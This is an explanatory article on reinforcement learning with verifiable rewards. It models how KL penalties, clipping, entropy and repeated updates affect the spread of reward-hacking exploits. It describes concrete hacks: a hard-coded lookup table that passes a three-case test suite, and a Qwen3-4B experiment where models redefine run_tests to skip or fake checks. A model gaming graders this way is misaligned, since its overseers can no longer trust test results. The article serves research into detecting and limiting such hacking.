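# How KL penalties, clipping bounds, entropy settings and repeated updates affect the spread of exploits in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

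## Where do these four settings enter the training of a reasoning model?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model writes several responses to a problem, a test suite or an answer checker scores each one, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the responses that scored well. Developers apply it mainly to mathematics and code. It became widely known through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reported that rewards for correct final answers were enough to make a model write long chains of reasoning and check its own work.

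A program can check only some of what a task demands, so a response may earn the reward without doing the task. Training will then make that response more probable. Such a response is called an exploit, and the behaviour is called reward hacking. Four training settings control how far and how fast a model moves toward whatever earned reward: the KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, the upper clipping bound on how much credit a token gets for becoming more probable, the entropy bonus and sampling temperature that keep outputs varied, and the number of updates on each batch. Developers usually explain their choice of settings in terms of exploration, stability or cost.

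### One coding problem, eight attempts

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that counts the primes below n and gives three examples: 4 for n = 10, 25 for n = 100 and 168 for n = 1000. The test suite checks the same three values of n.

Training begins with sampling. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. It generates each response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a complete response is called a rollout. The rollouts for one prompt form a group. Here each group has eight rollouts, as in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's open model family. DeepSeek drew 16 per question for R1, and 64 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the algorithm described below.

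Next, a separate process runs the tests. If two programs pass all three tests and the other six fail at least one, the rewards are two ones and six zeros. Recipes differ on whether to give partial credit, and the Olmo team tried both an all-or-nothing reward and one equal to the share of tests passed. Recipes also differ in where the tests come from. For about half of the coding problems in Olmo 3's reasoning run, GPT-4.1 wrote both a solution and the test cases. The team kept the problems whose solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests that the solution failed.

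The algorithm then computes each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If all eight programs had passed or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

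Finally the model's weights change, so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less so.

Of the two programs that passed, one tests each number for divisibility. The other is a table with three entries that returns 4, 25 or 168 and would fail for n = 50. The table is an exploit, yet it receives the same advantage, +1.73. It is one of the eight rollouts, which gives a hack rate of 12.5%, and one of the two rewarded rollouts, which gives a hack fraction of 50%. The two measures can diverge during training because the hack rate also depends on how many rollouts fail.

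Real data sets allow exploits of this sort. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of training techniques led by Alibaba, describes models that reached the right answer to true-or-false mathematics questions through faulty reasoning. The researchers removed many such questions from their training data.

### The objective, term by term

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turns these steps into one quantity for the update to increase:

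$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\frac{1}{G\,L_i}\Big\{\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\}\right]$$

G is the group size, $L_i$ is the length of the i-th response in tokens, and $A_i$ is its advantage. The two sums and the fraction after them average over the tokens of each response and then over the group, and the outer expectation averages over prompts and randomly sampled rollouts. DeepSeekMath used a single ε for both clipping bounds. The separate bounds come from *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that many later projects copied.

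The probability ratio $r_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current policy $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that sampled the batch. If a token's probability was 0.50 at sampling and is 0.65 now, its ratio is 1.3. When $A_i$ is positive, maximizing $r_{i,t}A_i$ alone would keep pushing that ratio higher.

When the advantage is positive and the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, the minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so the token adds nothing more to the gradient. With an upper bound of 0.2, the token in the example no longer contributes, since 1.3 exceeds 1.2. Under the 0.4 that NVIDIA chose for *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a long training run on a small model, the update would still raise its probability. When the advantage is negative, the token's gradient vanishes once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$.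 Clipping never moves a token's probability back, and other tokens in the same update can still push it past the bound. Clip-higher means setting $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ above $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$, which the DAPO team did to leave more room for unlikely tokens to become more likely.

The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that usually dates from the start of training, and β sets its price. In practice GRPO estimates the divergence at each sampled token as

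$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1.$$

This is zero where the two models agree and positive everywhere else. Before multiplication by β, a token whose probability has doubled relative to the reference model adds a penalty of 0.19, and one whose probability has halved adds 0.31. Clipping and the KL penalty both limit change, but they measure it from different starting points. The clipping ratio is measured from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is updated with each new batch, whereas the reference model stays fixed for hundreds of steps or for the whole run.

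Entropy enters training through a bonus that is not part of the formula. It measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are, and equals −Σ p ln p over the possible tokens. With two possible tokens at 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two tokens. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06. The bonus adds the average entropy, times a small coefficient, to the objective, so keeping the probabilities spread out raises the objective slightly. The coefficient in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is 0.001.

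The sampling temperature T affects which rollouts the policy draws, before an entropy bonus affects how the update uses them. The sampler divides the model's raw token scores by T before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. For the pair at 0.9 and 0.1, NVIDIA's temperature of 1.2 raises the less likely token's probability to 0.14, while a temperature of 0.7 lowers it to 0.04. DeepSeek used 0.7 in the second reinforcement-learning stage of R1 because higher values produced incoherent text there.

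Both devices address what NVIDIA's researchers call entropy collapse, in which the output distribution becomes sharply peaked early in training and the model settles on a narrow set of responses. This affects GRPO more than most methods, because near-identical rollouts tend to earn identical rewards, which makes their advantages zero.

The number of updates per batch is also set outside the formula, in the training loop. In DeepSeekMath's algorithm it is μ, the number of times the policy is updated on the objective before new responses are sampled. Larger projects more often split one large batch into mini-batches. For R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time, divided them at random into 16 mini-batches and went through them once. Each response was used in only one update, but by the sixteenth update the policy had changed fifteen times since generating the responses.

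### At the first update the ratio is 1

Immediately after sampling, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same model, so every ratio is 1. This lies inside any clipping range, so clipping has no effect yet. DeepSeekMath's appendix simplifies its analysis by assuming one update per batch, which removes the minimum and the clip from the formula.

With one update per batch, the probability ratio always equals 1, but its gradient still trains the model. *DeepTool* (2026), a paper on models that call tools, writes this ratio as a token's probability divided by a copy of the same number through which no gradient flows. The ratio's derivative is the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is then multiplied by the advantage. The result is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992. NVIDIA chose this form for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), with a single update per batch and no KL term,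 and credited the single update with better stability and accuracy. On the very first update of a run, a KL term has no effect because the policy still equals its reference.

Even with one update per batch, the sampling policy and the training policy do not always match exactly. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Many projects also run generation and training in parallel, so some rollouts come from a policy a few updates old. To correct for the mismatch between the two programs, the Olmo team multiplies each token's loss by a factor capped at 2. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a related correction for a system in which sampling and training run separately.

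### What published recipes use

The table gives the values that developers have published. "None" in the entropy column means the stated objective has no entropy term, and "not listed" means the description of the training settings gives no value.

| Recipe | KL weight β | Clip bounds (lower / upper) | Entropy bonus | Updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | not listed | none | 1 |
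| *DeepSeek-R1*, first RL stage | 0.001 | 10 / 10 | none | 16 |
| *DAPO* | no penalty | 0.2 / 0.28 | none | 16 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | 0.2 / 0.4 | none | 4 |
| *Olmo 3*, Think models | no penalty | 0.2 / 0.272 | none | 1 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | no penalty | drop out | none | 1 |
| *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* | 0.001 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.001 | 2 |

The missing clip value in the first row matters little, since DeepSeekMath made one update per batch. R1's value of 10 is the odd one. It puts the lower limit at −9, which no ratio can reach, and the upper limit at 11, so only an elevenfold rise within one batch would trigger it. DeepSeek gives its reasons: a smaller value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, and a larger one may make training unstable. (R1's formula writes the ratio for whole responses, though the remark about clipping speaks of tokens.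 A ratio for a whole response multiplies many token ratios together and so strays from 1 much more easily, which would make a bound of 10 less loose than it looks.)

The figure of one update per batch for Olmo 3 applies to its reasoning models. Its Instruct model, which was trained to give shorter answers, used four updates per batch. The figure of 2 in the last row comes from dividing the batch size of 32 by the mini-batch size of 16.

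*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) still uses DAPO's combination of no explicit KL penalty and a raised upper clipping bound, with bounds of 0.2 and 0.28. Entropy bonuses are rarer, and other settings often change along with them. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) lists three runs. One trains on the school-mathematics set GSM8K and another on several tasks, both with a clip bound of 0.2, a KL weight of 0.001 and no entropy bonus. The third trains on a broader reasoning data set with an upper bound of 0.3, a KL weight of 0.0001 and an entropy bonus of 0.001, along with larger groups and half the learning rate. Comparing published recipes therefore cannot isolate the effect of any single setting, which requires an experiment that changes that setting and holds the rest fixed.

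### Why many developers dropped the KL penalty

GRPO took the KL penalty from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer. A reward model is reliable mainly on text that resembles its training data. The penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where the scores are more reliable, and DeepSeekMath describes it as the standard guard against over-optimising the reward model. DeepSeekMath's penalty coefficient, β = 0.04, was itself used with a learned reward model, whereas later recipes use test suites and answer checkers.

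One argument for the KL penalty weakened when rule-based checks replaced learned reward models. The DAPO team chose a plain check of the final answer because reward models usually suffer from reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks for the same reason, although it kept a small KL weight. The premise that a rule is harder to fool than a network is plausible, and it is probably right for DAPO's mathematics problems, where each answer is a single integer. It is much less certain for a test suite that covers three inputs.

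DAPO gives a different reason for removing the penalty. Training from human feedback aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, whereas a model learning long chains of reasoning may have to move a great deal, so the DAPO team considers the restriction unnecessary. The Olmo team also wanted less-restricted updates, and reported that removing the penalty did not lead to over-optimisation or unstable training. Their practice had changed within the year. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) records a β of 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter predecessor, the largest value in any of these recipes.

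Other reasons for dropping the KL penalty are more practical. The reference model takes up memory, and a machine with two H100 processors could not hold both it and the policy for *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) say that recent projects with rule-based rewards have abandoned the penalty because it slows training and may not improve performance. They add that omitting it risks reward hacking when a reward model or another language model does the grading. The recipe in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) switches off the penalty so that the reward alone shapes the policy. This reasoning is sound if the reward is correct, but it makes training depend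 entirely on the checker.

A model can stay close to its starting point without the KL penalty. The *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) reports that, for a model trained mostly for perception tasks, the measured divergence from the reference stayed below 0.3 over 150 steps with the penalty off. That run was short and made one update per batch, so it is weak evidence about the long reasoning runs that the DAPO team had in mind.

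NVIDIA's researchers kept the KL penalty in *Scaling Up RL*, despite the trend toward removing it. They argued that the case for removal applies mostly to base models that have had no supervised training. Their own starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, and they found that a small penalty kept training stable and entropy up. When the penalty began to dominate the objective, they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. They also credited the penalty with limiting overfitting to spurious reward signals, a benefit that matters only if the checker is sometimes wrong.

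## How does an exploit that is almost never sampled become the usual response?

In the prime-counting example, one rollout in eight was an exploit. Many exploits start out much rarer, in at most one response in a thousand, and spread in two stages. The first, discovery, is when the policy first samples the exploit and the checker rewards it. The second, growth, is the rise in the exploit's probability over later updates. A setting can affect either stage without the other.

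### Discovery

If each rollout has probability p of being an exploit and a training step draws N rollouts, the chance of at least one exploit in that step is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each response has a probability p = 0.001 of using the exploit and each step samples N = 256 responses, a step has about a 23% chance of including at least one exploit, so the first arrives after four or five steps on average. The average wait is about 40 steps at p = 0.0001 and about 390 at p = 0.00001.

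A run of 400 such steps draws 102,400 responses. An exploit with p = 0.00001 has a 64% chance of appearing at least once, so two runs with the same settings can end differently by chance. With p = 0.000001, fewer than one run in ten would sample it.

The formula uses the same p for every prompt and keeps it constant until the exploit is first sampled, but training on honest solutions can raise or lower p before then. The starting value of p depends on the sampling temperature and the policy's entropy.

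### Growth at a single decision point

In a simple model, a response is one choice between an exploit, which always earns the reward, and an honest attempt, which always fails. The logit $z$ alone sets the exploit's probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

While p is far below 1/G, almost every group contains only failures and leaves z unchanged. A group contains exactly one exploit with probability of about Gp. The exploit's advantage is then √(G − 1), or 3.87 for a group of 16, and each failure's is −1/√(G − 1). *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO gives a lone success the same √(G − 1) advantage whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed.

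Raising z by a small amount changes the log-probability of the exploit at a rate of 1 − p and that of the honest option at a rate of −p. Averaged over the group, the gradient on z is

$$\frac{1}{G}\left[\sqrt{G-1}\,(1-p)+(G-1)\frac{p}{\sqrt{G-1}}\right]=\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G}.$$

Multiplying by Gp, the chance of drawing such a group, gives an expected gradient of √(G − 1)p. An update with step size η therefore raises z by η√(G − 1)p on average. When p is small, a change in z alters p by about p times as much, so each step adds

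$$\Delta p\approx\eta\sqrt{G-1}\;p^2.$$

Rarity slows growth twice over, because the policy seldom samples a rare exploit and because a given change in the logit adds little to a small probability. Under this law 1/p falls by the same amount, η√(G − 1), at every step. The waiting time from a starting probability $p_0$ is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{G-1}\;p_0}.$$

For G = 16, that is 258/η steps from p = 0.001 and 26/η steps from p = 0.01. The approximation fails once p approaches 1/G, but most of the steps have passed by then. Computing the expected update exactly for groups of 16 gives 268/η steps for p to rise from 0.001 to 0.5, including 236/η before it reaches 0.01. On a training chart, such an exploit would look negligible for most of the run and then take over quickly.

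The step size η measures how far one update moves this logit. It differs from the optimiser's learning rate because it also depends on the choice of optimiser, the length of the response and the structure of the network.

Drawing more groups per step tends to uncover the exploit sooner but doesn't change its expected growth, because the update averages over the groups. The first rewarded exploit has little effect by itself. In a batch of 16 groups of 16 samples, it raises z by only 0.015η. With η = 3, that raises p by less than 5% of its current value, and going from 0.001 to 0.01 takes about 50 such hits.

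Larger groups speed up growth, but only up to a point. Once p is well above 1/G, a typical group contains several exploits and each gets a smaller advantage. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the advantage of a success in a large group, √((1 − p)/p). Putting this into the two-option model gives growth of $\eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$ per step, and for a small starting probability the wait becomes about 2/(η√p). An exploit that starts ten times rarer then takes about three times as long to spread, instead of ten times.

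### What the two-option model leaves out

The exploit grows fastest when honest attempts always fail, as assumed so far. In groups of 16, a rare exploit's average advantage falls from 3.87 to about 1.9 when 20% of honest attempts succeed, and to about 1.0 when 49% do. The waiting time is inversely proportional to this advantage, so the exploit should take about four times as long to spread on problems the model solves half the time as on problems it never solves.

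Treating the exploit as one choice ignores how many choices it takes. A path with p = 0.001 might consist of two choices of about 3.2% each. Every rewarded sample then raises the logits of both choices, so the path's probability grows nearly twice as fast as that of a single choice that starts at 0.001. But each update also reinforces the many tokens unrelated to the exploit.

Treating a logit in isolation also leaves out the effect of shared parameters. In a real network, an update on one problem changes the probabilities on other problems. An exploit can therefore spread to prompts where the policy has never sampled it, and training on honest solutions can make the exploit more or less likely.

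This model omits clipping, which matters only with several updates per batch. It also omits the KL term, the only thing that would pull p back toward its value under the reference model. As a result, p never falls, and any exploit with a nonzero starting probability eventually becomes the usual response.

### A test with planted words

The growth law predicts how waiting time depends on the starting rate. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reports an experiment that measured that relationship. Prime Intellect trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model, to write stories about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded the appearance of one chosen word that the prompt never mentioned. Training lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

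The last two columns of the table scale the two waiting-time formulas so that both match "midnight".

| Word | Starting rate | Measured steps to 50% | Steps if wait ∝ 1/p | Steps if wait ∝ 1/√p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | just over 100 | 175 | 56 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 91 | 40 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 60 | 33 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 4 | 8 |

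"Tuesday" was at 47.7% when training stopped. For the three rarest words, the measured times fall between the two formulas. Rarity delays the takeover, but less than the p² law implies. The starting rates are rough. They exactly match 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 occurrences in 640 responses, which suggests that the rate for "Tuesday" comes from a single story.

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to spread and that a low starting rate only slows it down. That holds for the words it tested, the rarest of which appeared about once in 600 responses, but those tests provide little evidence about much rarer exploits. Under the p² law, an exploit that appears once in a million responses would take a thousand times as long to spread as one that appears once in a thousand. In practice, some exploits are too rare to spread within any run that a developer would pay for.

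The shape of the curve fits the two-option model better. In a set of runs that rewarded the word "silver", the share of responses containing it stayed near zero and then climbed to about one half in roughly 20 steps. The variance of this reward within groups peaked when between 34% and 58% of responses contained the word. In the model, the push on the logit equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is also largest when half the rollouts are exploits.

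Those runs also varied the honest task, which was to follow a list of writing rules. When the model had to follow every rule to earn any credit, it almost never earned any, and "silver" reached 50% after 38 steps. When the model could earn partial credit and gradually raise its score, the word took 58 steps in one version and 77 in another. In two versions so easy that the model scored full marks from the start, it took 47 and 51 steps. When nearly all rollouts fail the honest task, or nearly all pass it, the planted word accounts for almost all of the advantage.

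### Qwen3-4B and the run_tests function

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a more realistic exploit than a planted word: the model's own code can replace the grader. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They told the model in each prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but not that it could override the real grader by defining a function with the same name in its answer.

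A response counts as a hack if it passes its own version of run_tests but fails the real tests. Some hacks defined a function that returned without checking anything. Others printed the results instead of comparing them with the expected values, or included only a few test cases with hard-coded answers. A correct solution and a successful hack earn the same reward, 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles.

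Each step used 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 problems. The KL weight was 0.001, the learning rate 0.00007 and the sampling temperature 0.7. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and turned off the model's reasoning mode. They list no clipping bounds, but they describe the algorithm as on-policy GRPO, which normally means one update per batch, so clipping would have no effect.

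Before training, hacks and failed attempts to hack made up 0.09% of responses. In all three 200-step runs of the team's first series, hacks began to outnumber correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps, which corresponds to a hack fraction of roughly 50%. On held-out problems, the trained models hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of responses they solved the problem but still overrode the grader. The hack fraction was therefore between 79% and 85%, depending on how many of the remaining responses were correct.

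The evaluation used other names for the grading function, so the models had learned more than just writing the string "run_tests". Confusion about the function's purpose may explain some of the behaviour. When the team stated in the prompt that run_tests raises an error if any test fails, the final hack rate was only about 21%, though this was a single run.

Wong and colleagues later trained the model for 400 steps with each of ten random seeds, which changed the order of the problems and the sampling. The model learned to hack in all ten runs, though it began earlier in some than in others. On an easier set of problems, it did so in only six of ten runs. Outside users of the released code have reported runs in which hacking clearly took over and runs with almost no hacking.

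### How well the growth law fits

At a starting rate of 0.09%, each step had about a 21% chance of including at least one attempt, so the first probably came within the first few steps. But the 0.09% includes failed attempts, which earned no reward. If only a tenth of the attempts succeeded, the first rewarded one would take about 44 steps on average. The published figures do not show how many of the 80 to 100 steps passed before the first rewarded attempt and how many passed while the exploit spread.

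Under the p² law, an exploit that starts at a rate of 0.09% takes 287/η steps to take over, so a takeover after 80 to 100 steps implies an η of about 3. This doesn't test the law, because some value of η would fit any takeover time. The easier problems provide a better test. The model initially solved 20% of the standard set and 49% of the easier one. Given the advantages calculated above, the takeover should take 1.9 times as long on the easier set, which adds 70 to 90 steps. In the runs that did hack, it came about 70 steps later. The law predicted the direction and rough size of this delay correctly, but the close agreement is partly luck, since average solve rates don't show the large differences between problems and the rates change during training.

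When Wong and colleagues gave partial credit for each test passed, the first hack appeared no later than without it. The time from the first hack to the takeover grew longer, because the first 50 hacks had smaller advantages on average. The overall delay was not statistically significant, so this is only a hint that advantages affect the spread of hacks but not their discovery.

The law also wrongly predicts that every exploit eventually becomes the usual response. In four of the ten runs on easier problems, the model never hacked, and extending all ten from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent correct answers act as a regulariser. One way this could happen is that the model learns to solve most of its training problems honestly, leaving few groups with the mix of successes and failures that an exploit needs to spread.

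The model must have carried the exploit over from the problems where it had earned a reward to the rest. By the time of the takeover it had seen each problem only once or twice, too few times for the exploit to have grown separately on each. The training set has 992 problems, so at 16 per step a full pass takes 62 steps.

Related behaviour can also help the exploit spread. In another set of runs, the researchers used the true labels to remove every hack from the reward-driven part of the update, but hacking still took over in four of ten runs. The training still rewarded correct solutions that happened to override the grader, which was enough to make overriding common. For an exploit like this one, the relevant starting rate is how often the model defines run_tests and earns a reward, whether or not its solution is correct.

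EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports much less success in producing hacking. The researchers tried single-turn and multi-turn training with different exploit mixtures and hyperparameters, but their models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Such a prompt probably raises p before the first update. Under the p² law, a tenfold increase in p shortens the wait tenfold, so a takeover that would otherwise need thousands of steps could happen within an ordinary run.

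## What changes when the same batch is used for several updates?

A rare exploit spreads slowly when each rewarded sample is used in only one update, because the policy has to sample the exploit again before it can be reinforced again. A second update on the same batch can reinforce it without a new sample.

### One success, four updates

Suppose the two-option model has a batch of 16 groups of 16 rollouts, a step size η of 3 and an exploit with probability p = 0.001. One of the 256 rollouts is an exploit and earns the reward. The upper clipping bound is 0.2, and the trainer goes through the whole batch repeatedly.

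| Update | Ratio before the update | Rise in the logit | Exploit's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.045 | 0.001046 |
| 2 | 1.046 | 0.047 | 0.001097 |
| 3 | 1.097 | 0.050 | 0.001153 |
| 4 | 1.153 | 0.052 | 0.001215 |
| 5 | 1.215 | almost 0 | 0.001215 |

Each update raises the exploit's probability slightly more than the last, because the objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio, which rises with each update. One update raises the probability by 4.6%, and four raise it by 21.5% in total. Clipping depends on the ratio before each update, so it first blocks a further increase at the fifth update.

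Extra updates speed up an exploit's growth less when a batch contains more examples of it. If three groups contain one each, the ratio passes 1.2 after two updates. If five groups do, it passes 1.2 after one, and later updates add almost nothing. Reuse therefore speeds growth most while the exploit is rare, which is when growth takes longest. Averaging over the number of exploits a batch is likely to contain, the exploit grows from 0.001 to 0.01 in roughly 25 batches with four updates per batch, compared with 79 with one.

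That is about 100 updates instead of 79, so each update achieves less. The number of exploits in an old batch is fixed, whereas fresh rollouts would contain more as p rises. Consistent with this, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* that their web-search agent learned faster when they replaced GRPO with RLOO, an algorithm that always trains on fresh rollouts. They suggest that fresh data may let a policy move further from its starting point in the same number of updates.

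### Passes, mini-batches and stale rollouts

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open reasoning models, combines repeated passes and mini-batches in one formula:

$$N_{\text{SGD}}=\frac{D_R}{D_T}\times N_{\text{reuse}}$$

$N_{\text{SGD}}$ is the number of updates per batch, $D_R$ is the number of prompts in the batch, $D_T$ is the number in each mini-batch, and $N_{\text{reuse}}$ is the number of passes.

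With mini-batches, the lone exploit contributes to only one update, but that update averages over fewer groups. If the trainer splits the 16 groups into four mini-batches, the exploit is in one group out of four, so its contribution is four times larger than in a full batch. Its probability rises by 20% in a single update, about as much as in four passes over the full batch. Clipping does not limit this rise, because the ratio is still 1 when the update begins. It could only limit another exploit in a later mini-batch. These figures assume that the step size is the same for a mini-batch as for a full batch, which is only approximately true of optimisers that rescale their gradients.

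In asynchronous training, where generation and updates run in parallel, a rollout may be several updates old when the trainer first uses it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag while a response is written from the lag while it waits to be used, and reports that admitting older rollouts slows early learning. When an exploit is growing, stale rollouts contain it less often than rollouts from the current policy would. This should delay its growth, whereas repeated passes over the same batch speed it up.

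In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) tried 1,024 updates per batch; they describe four as a typical choice. With ordinary clipping bounds, more and more tokens fell outside the permitted range and accuracy levelled off early. When they let the probability ratio range from 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed. They traced the collapse to failed responses that were already very unlikely under the policy but that training kept making less likely.

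Clipping can be enough to preserve accuracy when the number of updates is smaller. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a model with one billion parameters on school mathematics and split each batch into 32 updates. With clipping, final accuracy was 52% to 54%, about the same as with one update per batch (53%). Without clipping, it was 46% to 49%. Neither study measured reward hacking.

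### Rank bias in theorem proving

The best evidence that extra passes help rare rewarded responses comes from formal mathematics. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that writes proofs in the Lean language. A program checked each proof and gave a reward of 1 if it was valid and 0 otherwise. Training went through the 9,600 theorems once, with 32 attempts at each.

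The measure of success was pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds. Ordinary GRPO, with one pass over each batch and a KL weight of 0.02, clearly improved pass@N for N up to 16. For large N, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original. It became more reliable on theorems it could already prove but lost some proofs that the original model found only occasionally.

To find out why, He and colleagues took the valid proofs sampled for the first 800 theorems and ranked them within each group by their probability under the original model. They then checked whether training had made each proof more likely. Proofs that were already probable usually became more likely, and the least probable ones almost never did. They call this rank bias, and they found the same pattern in a small artificial task with 128 possible actions.

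They suspect the optimiser, since nothing in GRPO's objective favours probable solutions. Competition between solutions may be enough to explain it. Suppose a common proof has a probability of 0.60, a rare one 0.01 and failure 0.39, and a group contains 19 copies of the common proof, one of the rare proof and 12 failures. Both proofs earn the same advantage, but the common proof's logit rises 19 times as much because it was sampled 19 times as often. The probabilities must sum to 1, and the common proof gains so much that the rare one becomes less likely, even though it was sampled and rewarded.

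He and colleagues argue that further passes can correct this. The first updates push the probable proofs past the clipping bound, where they stop contributing, and later updates act on the rare proofs still within it. In the example above, with η = 3 and 15 other groups in the batch, the common proof's ratio passes 1.2 at the fourth update, and the failures have already stopped contributing. From the fifth update on, only the rare proof contributes. By then it has lost 7% of its probability, and it regains less than 1% per update, so the correction works in this model, but slowly.

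The researchers tested two and three passes, as well as an "unlikeliness reward", which reduces the reward for a valid proof by up to a quarter depending on how probable the proof already is. The last column of the table shows how many training theorems the model proved in at least one of its 32 attempts.

| Run | Passes | KL weight β | Unlikeliness reward | Theorems proved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
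| No training | none | none | no | 7,707 |
| Default GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | no | 7,860 |
| Two passes | 2 | 0.10 | no | 8,008 |
| Three passes | 3 | 0.10 | no | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | yes | 8,023 |
| Two passes and unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | yes | 8,065 |

Extra passes also improved pass@N for large N on 200 held-out theorems and increased the number of different proofs per step. Rank bias remained with two and three passes, but training reinforced all valid proofs more strongly, including rare ones.

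The multi-pass runs also had five times the default KL weight, so their results in the table could be due to either change or both. He and colleagues therefore ran a control with one pass and a KL weight of 0.10. The higher weight kept pass@N from deteriorating but hardly improved it over the original model, and the rarest proofs still did not become more likely. This supports the claim that the extra passes made the difference, although the researchers do not report how many theorems the control proved.

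A third pass brought no further gain in theorems proved, and training became unstable with four. Generating and checking a batch took about 120 seconds, and each pass added about 70, so a step took 37% longer with two passes than with one, and 74% longer with three. Because of the added time, the researchers preferred the unlikeliness reward.

### What this implies for exploits

Extra passes may also help rare exploits spread, but this is an inference rather than a finding. He and colleagues rewarded only valid proofs, so the rare solutions they amplified were ones they wanted. But GRPO's update depends only on a response's reward and its probability, so if a checker accepts an exploit, the update treats it exactly like an unusual proof.

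The effect on an exploit should depend on which other responses in the group earned a reward. If the model never solves a problem honestly, the exploit has no competition, so even the first update makes it more likely, and each further pass adds to the gain until clipping stops it. If the model often solves the problem, the honest solution acts like the common proof, and a single update may make the exploit less likely. Extra passes could then remove this effect by pushing the honest solution past its clipping bound. An unlikeliness reward would help the exploit even more, because it would give the exploit more reward than a common honest solution as long as the exploit stayed rarer.

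Extra passes over a batch can affect how quickly an exploit already in it spreads, but they cannot uncover a new one because the rollouts stay the same.

### Lost entropy can prevent discovery

More updates per batch also make the policy less varied, which can keep it from finding new exploits. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without a KL penalty, splitting each batch into one, two or four mini-batches and keeping the other settings fixed.

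| Updates per batch | Final entropy | Average accuracy on mathematics tests | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |

Using each batch for four updates instead of one raised the reward on training problems by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it raised test accuracy by less than one percentage point. Jin and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the training set. A spreading exploit could produce the same gap, but they did not look for one, and memorised answers are a simpler explanation.

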